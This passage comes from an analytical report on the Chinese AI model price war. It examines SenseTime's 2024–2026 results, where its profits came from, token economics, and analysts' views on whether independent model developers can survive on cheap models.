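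Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, took a firmer position in December 2024, when he said his company would refuse to "blindly burn money on unprofitable traffic" (Sun, 2024, *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee*). He still wanted 01.AI to build the most cost-effective models, and he expected cheap, capable models to produce a wave of new applications in 2025. Turning away unprofitable customers saves cash, but the risk is that a developer with few users has few tokens over which to spread its training cost.

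Liu Gang, an economist at the Chinese Institute of New Generation AI Development Strategies, expressed the view closest to Xu Li's July remarks. He told the Global Times in June 2024 that price wars might win market share for a while, but that long-term success depended on technical progress and differentiation. Two years later, according to Hong, SenseTime's Lin Dahua said much the same about price wars. He added that customers come back for the best service at a competitive price, not because a technology is the best. Lin's remarks aren't evidence of what Xu Li thought in 2024.

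### Xu Li's remark of August 2026

Xu Li eventually mentioned price competition in a statement that SenseTime (2026) issued with its half-year results. He said the company's approach would let it "move beyond pure price competition" through differentiated technology and services. The approach combines one family of models, SenseCore as a "Token Factory" that produces tokens cheaply, and an "Agent Harness", software that lets models use tools and carry out whole tasks. He said the infrastructure would reduce the cost of tokens and strengthen SenseTime's "cost-based pricing power".

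These points repeat the themes of 2024, infrastructure that lowers costs and products that stand out. The two still lead to different ways of competing. Pricing power from low costs mainly lets a company undercut competitors or earn more at the market price, so it is an advantage within price competition.

SenseTime now also rejected the first step of the commoditization argument, writing in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) that tokens are "not merely homogeneous compute outputs" because their value depends on how intelligent, accurate, reliable and fast the model is. Earlier that month, Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) had treated DeepSeek's cheap V4 Flash as a sign that some of the world's most capable software was quickly becoming a commodity. SenseTime said its own SenseNova 6.8 Flash-Lite beat V4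 Flash on several tests of office work.

The company plans to move gradually from charging for tokens to charging for finished tasks. If an AI agent uses 2 million tokens to research and write a market report, those tokens bring in 1 yuan at 0.5 yuan per million. A customer who would otherwise pay an employee for a day's work might pay 50 yuan for the report, and has no reason to care if the price of tokens halves. But if several companies' agents can write an equally good report, customers can compare report prices as easily as they now compare token prices.

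## Can an independent developer live on cheap models?

The evidence up to late 2026 doesn't show that an independent developer can live on cheap models. After two years of low prices, SenseTime has higher revenue and smaller losses, but it doesn't publish what it earns from models alone. Zhipu and its Hong Kong-listed competitor MiniMax, which depend more on their models, were still losing money in August 2026 and had just raised billions of dollars from investors.

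### SenseTime's results since 2024

In the first half of 2024 SenseTime took in 1.05 billion yuan from generative AI, 256% more than a year earlier. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of what it sold, was 44.1%. It still lost 2.48 billion yuan, according to SenseTime's *截至2024年6月30日止六個月之中期業績公告* (2024). The table continues these figures to mid-2026 and adds EBITDA, which is earnings before interest, tax, and the gradual loss of value of machines and other assets (depreciation and amortization).

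| Half-year | Revenue | Generative AI revenue | Gross margin | Net profit or loss | EBITDA | Operating loss before "other gains" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, 2024 | 1,740 | 1,051 | 44.1% | −2,477 | −2,041 | −2,668 |
| Second, 2024 | 2,032 | 1,353 | 42.0% | −1,829 | −1,102 | −2,400 |
| First, 2025 | 2,358 | 1,816 | 38.5% | −1,489 | −848 | −2,094 |
| Second, 2025 | 2,656 | 1,814 | 43.2% | −293 | +376 | −1,275 |
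| First, 2026 | 2,911 | 2,327 | 41.4% | +617 | +1,388 | −1,182 |

*Million yuan. Second-half figures are the full year minus the first half.*

SenseTime's generative AI revenue more than doubled in two years, but its annual growth slowed from 256% to 28%, and revenue in the second half of 2025 was no higher than in the first. The company's gross margin fell to 38.5% in early 2025, then recovered to over 41%. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2025* (2025) attributes the fall to higher hardware and data-centre costs.

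SenseTime's gross margin was almost 70% in 2021, according to the five-year summary in its *Annual Report 2025*, and 44% in 2023. Most of the decline since 2021 therefore came before ByteDance's first price cut. If SenseTime had earned most of its revenue from selling tokens, the collapse in token prices after May 2024 should have reduced its margin sharply, unless its own costs fell just as fast.

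### Where the profit came from

SenseTime's EBITDA turned positive in the second half of 2025, for the first time since the company listed in December 2021. SenseTime's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* shows 1.92 billion yuan of "other gains" for the year, including 1.28 billion in the second half. They came mostly from investments that had risen in value and from companies that SenseTime had spun off or sold. Without these gains, second-half EBITDA would have been about minus 900 million yuan. KrASIA's *SenseTime narrows losses in 2025 as generative AI drives growth* called the improvement "incomplete" because EBITDA and operating cash flow were still negative for the full year.

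The same goes for the first half of 2026, when SenseTime reported its first net profit as a listed company, 617 million yuan. Other gains were 2.13 billion, including 521 million from revaluing subsidiaries that SenseTime gave up control of and now holds as joint ventures. SenseTime recorded a net cash outflow of 130 million on such disposals. Its adjusted result, a loss of 386 million, leaves out changes in the value of investments but still includes the 521 million. Without that gain, the adjusted loss would have been about 907 million.

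Excluding all of these gains (the table's last column), the loss still fell from 2.67 billion to 1.18 billion yuan in two years, while revenue grew by two thirds. But the largest part of the improvement, 623 million, came because SenseTime wrote off far less of the money customers owed it and, in early 2026, reversed some earlier write-offs. Lower spending on research, administration and sales contributed 412 million. Higher gross profit, the part that growth in AI sales could explain, contributed 440 million.

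SenseTime covered its cash shortfall by selling new shares, which raised 12.4 billion yuan between January 2024 and June 2026. Over the same period, its operations used 5.0 billion yuan, and it spent another 6.6 billion on property and equipment. Operating cash flow was positive in the second half of 2025, but operations used 764 million yuan in the first half of 2026.

### Models or rented computers?

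Even a clean operating profit would not prove that selling access to models is profitable. SenseTime's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2024* includes the company's SenseCore computing infrastructure in its generative AI category, along with models and applications. Generative AI revenue therefore includes money from a start-up that rents chips to train a competitor to SenseNova, as well as from a bank that buys SenseNova tokens.

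SenseTime does not publish separate revenue figures for models and computing. Its directors review the results of the group as a whole, so the notes to the accounts divide revenue only by region and by timing. In 2025 SenseTime recorded 970 million yuan over time, as it delivered services, and 4.04 billion yuan at a single point in time, as a company does when it hands over a finished system. Revenue from both models and computing can fall into either category.

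SenseTime's costs suggest that it doesn't live on selling tokens alone. Hardware and subcontractors made up 78% of the group's cost of sales in 2025, while a company that sold only tokens would spend mostly on running and replacing its own machines. One unnamed customer also accounted for 19% of revenue, or about 950 million yuan, which looks more like a large computing or systems contract than a bill for API calls.

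Token sales were probably a small business for SenseTime in 2025. The company reported handling 2.4 trillion tokens a day in July 2026, about 22 times the volume of a year earlier. That puts July 2025 at about 0.11 trillion a day, or 40 trillion a year. At roughly 4 yuan per million tokens, the reseller's price for SenseNova V6, that volume would have brought in 160 million yuan, about 4% of SenseTime's generative AI revenue in 2025. Even three times the volume would raise the share to only 13%. This rough estimate leaves out applications that SenseTime sells by subscription or as projects, so the rest of the generative AI revenue did not all come from computing.

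In August 2026 SenseTime first reported its recurring revenue, which comes from continuing contracts. It more than doubled in a year, from 510 million to 1.14 billion yuan, while all other revenue fell by 4%. This makes SenseTime's income more predictable, but the growth may not have come from model subscriptions, because contracts to rent chips can also recur.

### Is SenseTime an independent developer?

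SenseTime fits the definition, though imperfectly. Its consumer apps have had 45 million users in total, far fewer than ByteDance has, and its SenseCore cloud is specialised for AI rather than general. SenseTime's total revenue in 2025 was 5.0 billion yuan, a fifth of what Alibaba Cloud took in during a single quarter of 2024, so it cannot lose money on models for as long as Alibaba can.

SenseTime has three sources of money that a pure model company lacks. It rents out computing power, sells computer vision (1.08 billion yuan in 2025), and owns stakes in other AI companies. The rental business can grow when models get cheaper, but SenseTime can't rely on it to protect margins. The company attributed the fall in its 2025 gross margin mainly to the growth of its data-centre business, where margins had also slipped.

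SenseTime's survival is therefore weak evidence about whether a company that sells only models can survive. Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) are better test cases.

### Cuts and increases in 2026

Prices fell again in May and June 2026. DeepSeek's cheap V4 models set off this round, according to Chang's *DeepSeek V4 forces rivals to slash prices, rattling China’s cloud providers*. The phone and car maker Xiaomi cut the price of its MiMo-V2.5 model by up to 99%. Weekly use on the model marketplace OpenRouter grew more than tenfold, but it would have to grow a hundredfold to make up for a 99% cut.

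Other companies followed in June. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) reported that ByteDance launched a smaller video model at 23 yuan per million tokens, half the price of the standard version, and that Tencent cut the price of one of its models by nearly 70%. Alibaba took 50% off Qwen3.7-Max for a shopping festival. MiniMax halved the price of its new M3 models, but M3 had cost twice as much as its predecessor, so the cut may only have undone the increase.

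By August some prices were going up. *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) described leading developers as turning to higher prices and paid licences. Zhipu had raised its prices, and on 8 August DeepSeek announced a large increase. Morgan Stanley's analysts, in a report summarised by Wallstreetcn, suggested that DeepSeek did so because of strong demand for V4, the need to pay for research, and possibly higher inference costs on Chinese chips.

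Moonshot went furthest with Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters released in July. Morgan Stanley placed it and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max among the most capable and most expensive Chinese models. Moonshot lets others download and run K3, which would normally let a cloud company sell the model without paying to train it. But K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models to sign a separate commercial agreement if their annual revenue exceeds 20 million dollars. If such terms spread, cloud companies will have to help pay for training, and SenseTime, which hosted DeepSeek's models in 2025, will pay more to host other developers' models.

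### What an average price hides

Morgan Stanley calculated that the average output price of Chinese models rose 80%, from 12.2 yuan per million tokens in early 2025 to 21.9 yuan in the second quarter of 2026. The average covers ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, MiniMax, Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek, but not SenseTime. The analysts concluded that competition was moving from price to capability.

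An average of list prices can rise while customers pay less. Suppose a developer sells one model at 10 yuan, then cuts its price to 5 yuan and adds a stronger model at 30. The average list price rises from 10 to 17.5 yuan. If customers still use the cheaper model for nine tenths of their tokens, they pay an average of 7.5 yuan, a quarter less than before. Something like this probably happened in China, because the second quarter of 2026 had the higher average list price even though developers cut prices in May and June.

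The figure also leaves out input tokens, and it can't reflect discounts that large customers negotiate. It is decent evidence that developers can charge a lot for their newest models, but weak evidence that the price war has ended for ordinary work.

Morgan Stanley argued more convincingly that a company with a top model can easily release a smaller, cheaper version, while a company with a middling model finds it very hard to build a top one. Leading developers can therefore earn money from expensive models and still compete on cheap ones. That makes survival harder for an independent developer whose model is merely good, because it faces cheap versions of better models and has no expensive product of its own.

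### Efficient or just interchangeable?

Xiong Wei, an analyst at the investment bank UBS, argued in September 2026 that Chinese developers were not selling at a loss. Zhang's *Chinese AI Models Are Winning on Efficiency, Not Subsidies, UBS Securities Says* reports that their prices averaged 10% to 20% of global rates, yet most had gross margins of 20% to 40%. Xiong mainly credited the design of the models. Many use a "mixture of experts", a set of many small networks of which only a few run at a time. Kimi K3 has 896 of these networks and activates only 16 at each step, which keeps the cost of running it low. Cheaper electricity and land in China also help.

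In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans is gloomier about what developers will be able to charge. He expects models to become low-margin infrastructure once the current shortage of computing power eases. Most developers use much the same science and data and get much the same results, and he sees no network effect that would keep one of them ahead. He compares tokens to mobile data. Mobile traffic has grown enormously in 20 years and the industry takes in about a trillion dollars a year, but the value went to other companies that built products on top of the networks.

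Evans stresses that such comparisons predict nothing, and he names developments that would prove him wrong. The best models could become so expensive to build that only two or three companies can afford them, as happened with advanced chips. The jump to models with trillions of parameters suggests this could happen. But he notes that Meta and xAI's owner Elon Musk both rejoined the leaders within six months, so companies with enough money can still catch up.

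Xiong and Evans can both be right. Xiong describes the margin on running models today, and Evans asks whether competition will leave enough of it to matter. The price increases of 2026 don't settle Evans's question, because a shortage of computing power would raise prices even for interchangeable models. A better test will be whether developers can keep those prices when chips are plentiful again.

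### Why a gross margin can leave training unpaid

Evans cites widely reported margins of 40% to 50% on inference across the industry and points out that they exclude the cost of training the next model, which he puts at far more than current revenue. The margin also depends on a guess about how long the machines will last. Suppose a server costs 35 million yuan and brings in 10 million a year. Spread over five years, its cost is 7 million a year, so the margin before electricity is 30%. If the owner assumes seven years instead, the annual cost falls to 5 million and that margin rises to 50%.

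The training-cost example in the previous section dealt with a single model, but a developer has to keep paying for new ones. If it spends 1 billion dollars a year on research, it needs revenue of 2.5 billion to cover that at a gross margin of 40%, or 5 billion at 20%. Both figures exclude sales and administration costs.

These sums are realistic for China's independent developers. Morgan Stanley expected both Zhipu and MiniMax to spend over 1 billion dollars on research in 2027. It forecast that Zhipu's annual recurring revenue would reach 2 billion dollars in 2026, which would yield 800 million in gross profit at the top of Xiong's range of margins. It expected Zhipu to break even in 2028 at the earliest. In July 2026 Zhipu raised about 4 billion dollars from a share sale, more than half of it for training and computing power, and MiniMax raised about 2 billion from shares and convertible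 bonds.

SenseTime's gross profit still doesn't cover its research and development spending, but it covered 69% in the first half of 2026, up from 41% two years earlier. The share rose partly because SenseTime cut research spending, mostly on staff, while competitors were planning to spend more. Those cuts are sensible for a company that wants to stop losing money, but they could leave SenseTime with the merely good model that Morgan Stanley warns about.

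### Lin Dahua and Xu Li on competing by price

Hong reported that Lin Dahua, SenseTime's chief scientist, said in 2026 that price wars work only in the short term. DeepSeek cut prices in May and raised them in August, which supports his view. But ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were still offering cuts and discounts in June 2026, two years after the first round, so companies with other income can sustain a price war for years. A price war could also have lasting effects if it drove independent developers out of business. Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot were all still releasing models in 2026, though investors were covering losses at Zhipu and MiniMax.

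In March 2026, five months before his statement about moving beyond pure price competition, Xu Li said on SenseTime's results call that the company would keep reducing inference costs and make "unparalleled cost-performance a hard barrier". His words come from an English transcript that appears to be machine-translated.

If Xiong is right that efficient design is common among Chinese developers, SenseTime will find it hard to keep competitors out through low costs. Some of its savings are also small. Its system for matching computing to the supply of electricity cut the average price it paid for power by about 8% in the first half of 2026, which saved 12 million yuan, or 1% of gross profit. Its work on Chinese chips could matter more. SenseTime says it can run mainstream models on them at up to 2.5 times the manufacturers' baseline performance, which would be worth a lot if Chinese chips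 are indeed making inference more expensive for DeepSeek.
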